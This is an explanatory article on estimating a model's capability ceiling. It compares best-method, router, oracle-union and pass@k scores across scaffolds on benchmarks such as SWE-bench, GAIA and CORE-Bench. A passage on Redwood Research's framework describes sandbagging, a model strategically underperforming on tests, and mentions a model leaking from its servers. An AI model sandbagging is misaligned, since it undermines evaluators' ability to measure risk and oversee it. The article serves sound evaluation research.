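# Estimating a model's capability ceiling when different elicitation methods solve different tasks

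## What is a capability ceiling, and why does one model have many scores?

A capability ceiling is the highest performance that a stated kind of user could get from an AI model, using a stated class of methods within a stated budget. Most of the models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. Evaluators measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, such as puzzles, exam questions or software bugs, with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. A score is usually the share of tasks solved, and it depends on both the model and how the evaluator presents the tasks to it. One model may solve some tasks when simply prompted and different ones when it can run code, in which case it is unclear which score describes the model.

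In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a language model with a mathematical function. The function takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that might come next. The model has no test score until someone adds a program that cuts text into tokens, a rule for picking the next token from the token scores, and a way of turning the task into an input.

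An elicitation method is one complete set of such choices, a fixed way of getting a model to attempt a task. The simplest is prompting, which changes only the wording of the request. The evaluator might ask for step-by-step reasoning or include a few worked examples. Repeated sampling runs the same prompt many times, and the answers differ because picking tokens usually involves chance. An agent loop lets the model act in many steps and feeds the result of each action back to it. Tools let the model search the web or run code. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it on the kind of task being tested.

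A model's scaffold is the software around it that runs its agent loop, gives it tools and manages what text it sees. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding" for the prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and calls the loop the "harness". This distinction rarely matters for measurement, so "scaffold" can cover both.

### One puzzle, three methods

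The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks, 32,767 for fifteen, and 1,048,575 for twenty.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation before answering, to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) gave several models fifteen disks and asked for a short program that prints every move when run. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the first team had also tested. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a firm figure.

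*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) kept the move-by-move format and allowed no tools, but changed the scaffold. The system makes new calls to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for each move and shows it only the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position. It discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, and keeps sampling until one answer has three more votes than any other. The system solved the puzzle with twenty disks without an error.

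Suppose the model gets one step in a thousand wrong. It then has practically no chance of completing a million steps in a single pass without an error. But suppose it answers each step repeatedly until one of two candidate answers leads by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion steps, and the whole solution comes out right about 99.9 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that errors do not recur at the same steps. Meyerson and colleagues tested this with two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, and no step failed both times.

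Scores on ordinary agent benchmarks, not just puzzles, also depend on the scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web browsing and file reading. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. That gap excludes runs that crashed because of a software fault; counting them as failures cuts it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, so the loop doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points. The results went against Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, *How good is your harness?* reports that picking the best scaffold improves scores about as much as picking the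 best model, and that some scaffolds suit some models better than others.

### What a ceiling has to specify

The first factor is the budget, since a behaviour that doesn't appear in one attempt may appear in a thousand. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any given text, so with unlimited attempts and someone to recognise a success, it would "solve" every task that has a written answer. Real language models raise a milder form of the same problem, because they give many token sequences a probability above zero. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore uses the term "accessible support" for the behaviours a model can produce in practice under finite budgets.

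The class of methods matters just as much. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave twelve models puzzles about rearranging items into a target order using a fixed set of operations. The models scored 76 to 94 percent with tools and 17 to 42 percent with written reasoning alone. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces of ideal length added less than 3 points. Including tools would therefore raise the ceiling far more than including this sort of fine-tuning.

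A model's score also depends on who is using it. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can write malware from the claim that inexperienced programmers can write malware using it, and note that the second may be true when the first is not. A virologist who spots a wrong step and asks again will get more out of a model than a novice who can't spot the error.

Not every concern about a model's capabilities involves a user. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats a capability evaluation as a procedure that gives an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. It distinguishes two things an evaluator might want to bound.

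Human-bounding elicitation estimates how much capability a person could get out of the model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. The evaluator uses a red team, people whose job is to attack the system, as a stand-in for that person. Whether the bound holds then depends mostly on how the red team's labour and skill compare with that person's. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, probably have more of both than a lone terrorist.

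Generalization-bounding elicitation is meant to estimate how dangerous the model itself might become if inputs in deployment unlock behaviour that the tests did not. The standard example is sandbagging, where a model strategically underperforms on a test. A skilled red team's results are weak evidence about this danger. If the model underperforms under all ten of the team's methods, combining the ten scores does not correct for the underperformance, and the developer has to argue instead that sandbagging is unlikely or that training has removed it. Estimates that pool the results of several elicitation methods are mainly useful for the human-bounding question.

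Either bound also holds only while the methods used in deployment stay the same. Redwood Research points out that a developer probably cannot build a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community, which keeps publishing better scaffolds. But the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve, provided the model has not leaked from its servers in the meantime.

### Best method, perfect router, oracle union

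Suppose the class of methods is settled, and let p(i, m) be the chance that method m solves task i in one run. With N tasks, there are three natural ways to boil these chances down to one number:

- best single method = maxₘ (1/N) Σᵢ p(i, m)
- perfect router = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₘ p(i, m)
- oracle union = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − Πₘ (1 − p(i, m))]

The best single method is the one with the largest average over tasks, and its average is what a user gets by settling on it for everything. A router is a rule that picks the method for a task before any attempt, and a perfect router always picks the one with the best chance. The oracle union gives every method one run at every task and counts the task if any of them succeeds. (The product assumes that the runs are independent.) Here is a case with two tasks and two methods:

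| | Prompt alone | Agent loop | Better of the two | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Task B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.795 |

The best single method, the agent loop, scores 0.55. The perfect router scores 0.75 by using the prompt for Task A and the loop for Task B. The union scores 0.795.

The order is the same whatever numbers go into the table. A perfect router does at least as well on each task as any single method, so its average is at least as high. On each task, the chance that at least one method succeeds is at least as high as the best method's chance, even if the runs are not independent. The first two quantities are equal when the same method is best, or tied for best, on every task. The last two are equal when, on each task, either some method is certain to succeed or at most one has any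 chance of succeeding.

In practice, the router requires the user to know in advance which method suits which task, while the union requires running every method and knowing which attempt worked. The user can find out which attempt worked with a checker, a test of whether an attempt succeeded, such as trying a password to see if it opens an account. Where no checker exists, the user must rely on a selector, a rule or model that picks one of several answers without access to the answer key and can pick wrongly. Some of the union's lead would also appear if one method had several attempts (researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds).

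Evaluators observe only a solve set, the tasks that a given method solved in a given run, and not p(i, m) itself. With one run per method, they can't distinguish the perfect router from the oracle union, because the best recorded result on a task is a success whenever any method happened to succeed.

Researchers who build solvers for hard logic problems had this problem long before language models. In *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown ran 21 randomised solvers 50 times each on 50 problems and scored them by average running time, with a heavy penalty for failures. The best single solver scored 21,350 seconds. Choosing the solver with the best record over all 50 runs for each problem gave 8,367, and taking the fastest of one run per solver gave 5,961. No selector, meaning a method that picks a solver for each problem, could be expected to reach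 that last figure, though researchers had long used it as the bound on selector performance. About 15 percent of the apparent room for improvement over the best single solver was due to luck.

The choice among these scores can determine whether a developer adds safeguards. Suppose the two tasks in the table test a dangerous skill, and the developer has promised extra safeguards at a score of 0.60. (Frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers make such promises, often use thresholds of this kind.) Under its best single method, the model scores below 0.60, so the developer can release it without the extra safeguards. But if users can easily tell the two kinds of task apart, they can score 0.75 with it. If they cannot, a developer who relies on the router or union score may delay the release, restrict access and block legitimate requests to prevent a performance that nobody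 could have obtained.

Starace notes that when two teams each test their own model with their own best scaffold, the comparison mixes the quality of the models with the quality of the scaffolds. Scoring each model on the union of tasks it solves across methods makes this worse. The union can grow but never shrink as methods are added, so a model tested with ten methods will tend to beat an equally good one tested with two.

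### Does a scaffold reveal a capability or add one?

This assumes that whatever a model achieves with a scaffold counts as the model's own capability. Researchers disagree about this in the case of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately barred tools, arguing that they raise scores without improving reasoning, just as a student who integrates with software has not demonstrated any calculus. Lawsen answers that a model that writes the correct recursive program has clearly understood the puzzle, and that writing out the long list of moves tests something closer to transcription.

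Lawsen is right about the understanding, I think it fair to conclude from the programs, but the typing explanation does not cover everything.

On the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, far short of any output limit, and giving them the algorithm did not help. A model can know a procedure but be unable to carry it out at length, so whether it "can solve" the puzzle depends on whether that means knowing the procedure or carrying it out in full.

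Harding and Sharadin's account supports the view that elicitation "reveals" a capability. On their account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", a technical term that doesn't imply the model has intentions. An expert on Ming vases still has the skill in a badly lit room, and a better prompt is like better light. They don't extend this to every scaffold. When software chains many model calls together in complex ways, they think it is appropriate to call the result a new model, and they regard the boundary as largely a convention.

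Some evidence suggests that simple elicitation is often good enough to show what a model can do. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites a deliberately minimal scaffold that reportedly solves about 74 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. If so little software is enough, most of the skill is presumably in the model, though the study presents this as an intuition still to be tested.

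Other results look much more like addition. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. Its score rose by 0.275 on average over 72 runs, and the best scaffold raised it from 0.489 to 0.912. The paper's interpretation is that scaffolding "reallocates" reasoning, with the builder working out the structure of the task once and the weaker model handling the rest. The million-step Hanoi result also involves a little of this, since Meyerson and colleagues wrote the strategy into every prompt, although language models most often proposed that same strategy on their own.

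Li and Liu suggest a test for whether a method elicits a behaviour or creates it. The test was devised for training methods but can be used here. The method has elicited the behaviour if the unaided model already produces it occasionally under a larger sampling budget, but has created it if it appears only once search, tools or outside information have changed what the model can reach.

For a decision about risk, where the performance comes from matters less than who can supply what the model lacks. Anyone with a computer can use a code interpreter for free, so the ceiling for all these users should include its contribution. A strategy that took an expert to write counts toward the ceiling for experts, and toward everyone's once someone publishes it. A scaffold that contains the answers should not count toward any ceiling, because any model would score perfectly with it. When comparing two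 models, however, the evaluator needs to give both the same scaffolds, or at least put the same effort into building them, and report the scaffold along with the score.

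## How different are the tasks that different methods solve?

The oracle union equals the best method's score if every weaker method solves only tasks that the best method also solves. If the solve sets are independent, a few mediocre methods can together cover most of a benchmark. Real solve sets fall between these two extremes, and the measured overlap varies widely.

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) compared five leading open-source coding agents on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 issues reported in real Python projects. An agent solves an issue by writing a code change that makes the project's tests pass. All five agents used GPT-4o but had different prompts, workflows and tools. The best agent solved 147 issues, and the others solved between 102 and 119 each.

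| | At least one agent succeeds | All five agents succeed |
|---|---|---|
| If each weaker agent solved a subset of what the stronger ones solved | 147 | 102 |
| Observed | 184 | 52 |
| If the solve sets were unrelated | about 275 | about 3 |

The middle row is measured, and the other two are calculated from the agents' individual totals. The union of 184 is closer to the nested case than to the unrelated one because many issues are hard for every agent. All five agents failed on 116 of the 300 issues. Still, the best agent missed 37 issues (20 percent of the union) that GPT-4o solved in at least one other agent. Hao and colleagues call this headroom "scaffold-fixable". They report one total per agent and do not say how many runs it is based on.

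Methods also differ in which subjects they do well on, though this seems to matter less. In their main experiment, Hao and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini with eight existing methods on 13 sets of tasks from software engineering, data science, mathematics and app use. One method, OPRO, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt, had the best score of the eight on number theory (100 percent) and the worst on data wrangling (19 percent, against 38 to 48 for the rest). Yet picking the best of the eight for each set would have raised the average score by only 2.6 points over using the best single method throughout. On SWE-bench Lite, the share of tasks solved by at least one agent was 12 points higher than the best agent's share. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks were different, but it suggests that a task's subject is not enough to predict which method will solve it.

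### Equal scores on different tasks

In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data from a published scientific paper and has to run the code and report a particular result. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested three models on a corrected version with 39 tasks. They ran each model in three scaffolds: CORE-Agent, OpenCode, and the model developer's own coding agent (Claude Code for the Claude models, Codex CLI for GPT-5.4).

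| Tasks solved, of 39 | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's agent | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 32 | 35 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 32 | 36 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 33 | 37 or 38 | 39 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 percent in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, so it must have solved six tasks in each scaffold that it missed in the other. Across both scaffolds it solved 38 tasks, and it solved the remaining one in Claude Code.

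The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. For Opus 4.6 the union adds nothing, because CORE-Agent solved every task by itself. The same scaffold was by far the worst of the three for GPT-5.4, where it solved about half. A team that had tried CORE-Agent only with Opus 4.6 would have had no reason to test anything else, and would then have badly underestimated GPT-5.4. (The two figures for GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI come from two settings of how long the model reasons.)

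These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the scaffold. Opus 4.5 could write out extended reasoning before acting in OpenCode but not in CORE-Agent, and CORE-Agent had five hours per task while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. An elicitation method includes such settings, so it is fair to say that different methods solved different tasks, but it is less clear how much of the difference would remain if the scaffolds had the same reasoning settings and time limit.

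### A second method that adds one task

Rui Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, found much less difference in which tasks two methods solved. In Liu's pipeline, a "manager" model reads the issue, sends questions to a cheaper "worker" model, writes a plan from the worker's reports and reviews the resulting code. Only the worker can open files or run commands. On 50 issues from SWE-bench Lite, this pipeline solved 32 and a single agent solved 29. Both solved 28 of the same issues, so together they solved 33, one more than the pipeline alone.

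The four issues that only the pipeline solved tended to need a systematic search through several files. The one that only the single agent solved took a long series of debugging attempts, which a manager working from written reports could not easily direct.

The experiment varied the model as well as the method. In the pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed GPT-5-mini, while the single agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. One might expect the second model to make the solve sets differ more, so the small union is more striking. Rui Liu also held the model fixed by using GPT-5-mini in both pipeline roles. This pipeline solved 21 of the 50 issues, against 22 for GPT-5-mini alone, but Liu does not report how many issues both solved.

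The two methods disagreed on 10 percent of tasks in this case, compared with 31 percent for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. The scores would not have predicted this, since the CORE-Bench pair had identical scores but the larger disagreement.

### Which scaffold suits which model

Starace's GAIA study is the most carefully controlled of these comparisons. Starace preregistered it, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model plays three roles in turn and can go back to planning if the rater rejects an answer. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, it writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Each combination of model and scaffold had three attempts at each of 139 questions, 53 at Level 1 and 86 at the harder Level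 2.

These are the Level 2 accuracies, leaving out the runs that a software fault in Anthropic's interface cut short:

| Percent correct | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

The 28-point spread for Opus 4.7 is the gap between planner-actor-rater and ReAct, which had a different web browsing tool and no text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and the scores between them differed by less than 2 points for Opus and by 26 for Haiku.

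This matters for the claim that scaffold effects do not shrink as models improve. At Level 2, the spread across all three scaffolds was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. With tools held equal, the spreads were 26, 3 and 1. This decline is not a general rule, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, still had an 11-point difference between the two planning scaffolds, in the opposite direction from Haiku's. At Level 1, the spread across all three scaffolds did shrink within the Claude family, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

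Starace reports accuracies but not unions, and the accuracies only loosely constrain the unions. If one scaffold answers 84 percent of the questions correctly and another 82 percent, their union, the share that at least one of them answers correctly, could be anywhere from 84 to 100 percent.

Starace predicted that a scaffold that plans first would help with questions that come with a document to read, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF. Among ten combinations of model and level, only Opus at Level 1 supported this prediction, and that result disappeared once Starace excluded the runs with the software fault. However, there were only 16 such questions, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct, so planning could not improve their results on those.

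### How the same model comes to fail on different tasks

Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to sort the 56 failures from their scaffold comparison by cause:

| Cause of failure | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong metric or computation | 14 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ran out of time | 3 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Gave up without an answer | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Could not install required software | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
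| Fell back on reading a figure or searching the web | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounding or answer format | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 20 | 7 | 3 |

In OpenCode, the models failed because they never reached the end of the task. They spent their time on repeated repairs, could not install a package, or stopped. In CORE-Agent, they usually reached an answer and it was wrong. A paper whose code depends on old, conflicting software packages is therefore a likely failure in OpenCode, while a paper with several similar-looking results is a likely failure in CORE-Agent. This would produce different solve sets even when the totals match. (GPT-5.4 accounts for 19 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures, so the pattern partly belongs to that pairing.)

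The scaffolds also led the models to work in different ways. Opus 4.5 took its answer from an image of a figure in 62 percent of its CORE-Agent runs and 3 percent of its Claude Code runs. Reading a figure worked 93 percent of the time when the paper's code had run cleanly, but 47 percent when the agent had abandoned that code. Agents succeeded in 95 percent of cases when they diagnosed an error and fixed it, compared with 68 percent when they rewrote the code from scratch. The difference was the same size on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, which suggests that it didn't arise because harder papers forced more rewrites. Agents chose a direct fix 82 percent of the time in Codex CLI and 49 percent in CORE-Agent.

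One task required a result about the sharing of political news. In OpenCode, Opus 4.6 ran out of time trying to compile a statistics package that the result did not depend on. In Claude Code, the same model found the two scripts that mattered, ran them and calculated the answer directly. The older Opus 4.5, however, did not finish the task within 45 minutes in Claude Code, although it worked out the correct answer from intermediate data. It completed the task in CORE-Agent by removing the references to the missing packages.

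Cases like the last one are mostly due to budget limits. Opus 4.6 also failed a different task in Claude Code after fixing the bug and computing the right value, because time ran out before the system collected the answer. A longer limit would probably have turned both into successes and made the scaffolds look more alike.

Other failures come from small procedural details. Hao and colleagues describe coding agents that fixed a bug and then committed the change, as a human programmer would. The grading system collected only uncommitted changes, so it received an empty answer. Instructing the agents to check their submission first raised the pass rate by more than 2 percent. This failure hardly seems like a limit on what the model can do, but it lowers the score from the original scaffold as a real limit would.

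Information can also get lost between the parts of a scaffold. In Starace's study, 33 attempts failed at least once because the accumulated text exceeded the model's context window, and 27 of these involved Haiku 4.5 in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. In Rui Liu's pipeline, the manager sees only the worker's summaries, so a detail that the worker leaves out cannot enter the plan. The pipeline fixed one bug only because the worker noticed a missing parameter that the plan did not mention. Letting the manager read the files itself made things worse. On a development set of five issues, it tended to look at a file and wrongly declare that the bug was already fixed.

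### Why not put everything into one scaffold?

If different scaffolds solve different tasks, an obvious response is to combine all their parts in one scaffold. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu (2026) tested how well such parts work together. Liu ran the small model Llama-3.1-8B with all 32 combinations of five components: tools, an instruction to plan, a working memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt to reflect after each step.

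On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten runs. The score measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model did best with tools, step-by-step reasoning and reflection, solving 43 percent of the problems, compared with 24 percent with all five components and 22 percent with tools alone.

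The effect of a component thus depends on the task. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the HotpotQA score from 0.233 to 0.193 but raised accuracy on GSM8K from 22 to 33 percent. On average, planning lowered scores on both. A separate test with prompts of matched length indicated that longer prompts alone did not explain the loss. However, the model could take at most four steps and write at most 256 tokens in each, and extra components may hurt performance more under such tight limits than in a modern agent.

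Combining components lowered scores less in larger models. With Llama-3.1-70B, adding reflection to tools raised the HotpotQA score from 0.369 to 0.441, but using all five components brought it back down to 0.372. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the tested combinations scored within a quarter of a point of one another on a 100-point scale. Ming Liu ran these larger models only once per combination.

For a weak model, separate methods can probably solve some tasks that a scaffold combining all their components would fail. For a stronger model, the extra components may do no harm, but they didn't help Haiku. An evaluator who wants to know whether one scaffold can solve every task that the separate methods solve has to build that scaffold and test it.

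More elaborate scaffolds can also cost more to run. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed accuracy and cost for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models in more than one scaffold. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold built for a particular benchmark matched the accuracy of a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that some of this advantage may come from tuning on that benchmark. Switching to the specialised scaffold consistently lowered cost and raised accuracy on ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific tasks, but on GAIA it made some models cheaper and more accurate and others worse.

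An overlap figure based on one run per method can mislead when the methods differ in cost. If one method costs a hundred times as much as another, a user could run the cheaper one a hundred times for the same money, and it might then solve many more tasks than a single run suggests.

### What one run per method leaves open

Most of these overlap figures come from a single run or an unstated number of runs, so they mix differences between methods with luck. In the CORE-Bench comparison, suppose Opus 4.5 had an 82 percent chance of solving each of the 39 tasks in either scaffold. Two single runs would then disagree on 2 × 0.82 × 0.18 × 39, or about 11.5, tasks on average, and the observed number was 12. That average is the most that luck alone would produce if each task were equally likely to be solved in either scaffold. Luck probably contributed less, because real tasks vary in difficulty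 and both runs will tend to agree on the very easy and very hard ones. The different causes of failure also suggest a real difference between the scaffolds. But Nadgir and colleagues repeated only some of their Codex CLI runs, and without repeats in CORE-Agent and OpenCode, it is impossible to tell how many of the 12 disagreements were due to luck.

Rui Liu's results raise the same doubt on a smaller scale. Liu ran one configuration twice, with the same code, models and ten issues. The first run solved five and the second solved four, and the two runs disagreed on one issue. The pipeline and the single agent also disagreed on one issue. Ten issues are far too few to establish a rate, but these results show that the two methods could have disagreed this much even if they were equally good at every issue.

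A method can also change between versions of the same scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored about 40 percent higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.0, and that it issued about two-thirds as many commands in the later version. Two results reported for "GPT-5.1 in Codex CLI" may therefore come from methods that differ more than some methods with different names.

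Starace's three attempts per question could help separate the effect of luck from that of the scaffold if someone compared which questions were solved on each attempt. The published totals for the five coding agents on GPT-4o do not allow this comparison. The best agent missed 37 issues that others solved, and it is unknown how many of these it would have solved on a second try.

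## How much of the combined score comes from extra attempts?

An oracle union over m methods is also a union over m attempts, and extra attempts alone can raise the number of tasks solved. Suppose two methods each score 50 percent. If each has an even chance of solving every task, they will disagree on about half the tasks, and at least one will succeed on about 75 percent. Running either method twice would produce the same figures. If instead each method reliably solves a different half of the benchmark, the union is 100 percent, and running either one again adds nothing.

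To tell how much of the combined score comes from differences between the methods, an evaluator has to know how much a single method would gain from the same total number of attempts.

### Estimating pass@k

The direct way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success. This is noisy, because each task contributes only a yes or a no. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reduced the noise by making more than k attempts and using all of them. If n attempts at a task include c successes, their estimate for that task is

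pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. With five attempts and two successes, for example, there are ten possible pairs of attempts, and three of them contain two failures. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. Averaging over tasks gives the benchmark score.

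This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts in a given set fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The share of sets in which every attempt fails therefore also averages (1 − p)ᵏ.

A simpler formula plugs the observed success rate into the definition, giving 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ. In the example it yields 0.64, and on average it is too low. It treats the k attempts as draws with replacement from the n recorded ones, so it can count the same failure twice. If a model solves a task half the time, its true pass@2 is 0.75. Two recorded attempts will contain zero, one or two successes with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. The simple formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 for these outcomes, for an average of 0.625. The unbiased one gives 0, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.75. Chen and colleagues found that the shortfall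 does not fully disappear even when n is more than five times k. An evaluator who used the simple formula would underestimate how much re-running contributes and attribute too much of the union to differences between methods.

Extra attempts can raise a score substantially. Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved 28.8 percent of a set of 164 short programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2 percent with 100.

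### The comparison at equal cost

The fair comparison is between the union of m methods and pass@m of the best one, if all the methods cost the same to run. It splits the union's lead over the best single method into two parts:

union − best pass@1 = [best method's pass@m − its pass@1] + [union − best method's pass@m]

The first bracket is the gain from extra attempts. The second is the gain from using different methods, which can be negative if the other methods are much weaker.

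In the earlier two-task example, the union's entire lead over the agent loop comes from having a second attempt. The prompt solved Tasks A and B with probabilities 0.90 and 0.10, and the loop solved them with probabilities 0.50 and 0.60. The union scored 0.795, against 0.55 for a single run of the loop. But two runs of the loop would solve Task A with probability 0.75 and Task B with probability 0.84, which also averages 0.795.

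The methods still have different strengths. A perfect router scores 0.75 with one attempt, and 0.915 with two if it runs the prompt twice on Task A and the loop twice on Task B. A zero in the second bracket means only that one run of each method is no better than two runs of the loop. In *More Programs or More Rolls?*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call the router's lead over the best single method, which is 0.20 here, "stable complementarity".

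The comparison also needs to be with re-running the best method, not a typical one. If two methods solve a task with probabilities p and q, the chance of solving it with one run of each exceeds the average chance from running either method twice by ½(p − q)². This difference is never negative, so mixing methods will always look at least as good as re-running an average one, even when re-running the best one would be better.

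When costs differ, the cheaper method should get more attempts. Suppose the prompt costs 10 cents per run and the agent loop costs a dollar. For the $1.10 that the union costs, a user could run the prompt 11 times. That would almost certainly solve Task A and would solve Task B 69 percent of the time, for an average of about 0.84. The method with the lowest score on one attempt is then better than the union. (All these figures assume that someone can recognise the successful attempt.)

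The best method for one attempt may not be the best for many. Chen and colleagues got the highest pass@1 for one Codex model with a sampling temperature of 0.2, and the highest pass@100 with 0.8. A higher temperature makes the model's choice of tokens more random, so its attempts vary more. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, saw a similar pattern among scaffolds that a coding agent had written for HotpotQA, where the scaffold with the highest pass@1 did not have the highest pass@128.

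### Ten agents or ten runs of one agent

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (*Diversity Empowers Intelligence*, 2024) made an early comparison of this kind on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. They used the published solutions of ten different coding agents and ran each of three open-source agents ten times.

| Percent of issues solved | Ten different agents | Aider, ten runs | Agentless, ten runs | Moatless, ten runs |
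|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 26.6 | 21.7 | 20.4 | 15.9 |
| At least one of ten | 54.3 | 38.0 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| All ten | 4.7 | 10.7 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Choice of the review committee | 35.7 | 24.7 | 26.0 | 26.3 |

Combining ten agents added 28 points to the average score, while repeating one agent added 14 to 19. By this measure, extra attempts alone would produce between 50 and 70 percent of the gain from combining the ten agents. Moatless gained more in relative terms than the ten agents did, with a combined score 2.2 times its average, compared with 2.0 times for the ten.

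The comparison favours the ten agents in two ways. First, they used different models as well as different scaffolds, including GPT-4o, an older GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 54.3 percent combines results from several models rather than from several ways of eliciting one. Second, the repeated runs of Aider and Agentless averaged only 21.7 and 20.4 percent, while the published solutions from Aider and Agentless, which are among the ten, solved 26.3 and 27.3 percent.

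The best of the ten agents, AutoCodeRover, solved 30.6 percent in a single run. Zhang and colleagues did not run it ten times, but if repetition had added the same 14 to 19 points to its score, it would have reached 45 to 50 percent. Differences between agents and models would then account for roughly 4 to 9 points of the union's score, far less than the 24 points by which the union beat AutoCodeRover's single run. This is a rough guess, since the gain from repetition varies between agents.

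The review committee in the table is a selector. A language model reads the issue, the relevant code and the code before and after each proposed change, then explains the change and rates it from 1 to 10. It does this ten times per candidate, and the committee picks the candidate with the highest average rating. Choosing among the ten agents' solutions, the committee solved 35.7 percent of the issues, 5 points more than the best agent but 19 points below the union. Most of that gain came from the first five agents, since the committee solved 35.0 percent when choosing among their solutions alone.

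Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user with a limited number of candidates should take them from different agents. The committee gained 9 points over the average from ten agents, compared with 3 from repeated runs of Aider and 6 from repeated runs of Agentless. But it gained about 10 points from ten runs of Moatless, so the advice depends on how much the single agent's results vary between runs.

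### How task difficulty changes the answer

Ten runs of Aider solved 38 percent of the issues. They would have solved 91 percent if every issue had the same 21.7 percent chance of being solved on each run. Most issues must have been either much easier or much harder than average, and extra attempts add little for either kind. An evaluator therefore cannot predict pass@k from the average score alone.

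Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 CORE-Bench tasks with each of two scaffolds. The results differed on 12 tasks, and the model solved 38 with at least one scaffold. Both numbers are about what luck alone would produce if every task had the same chance of success.

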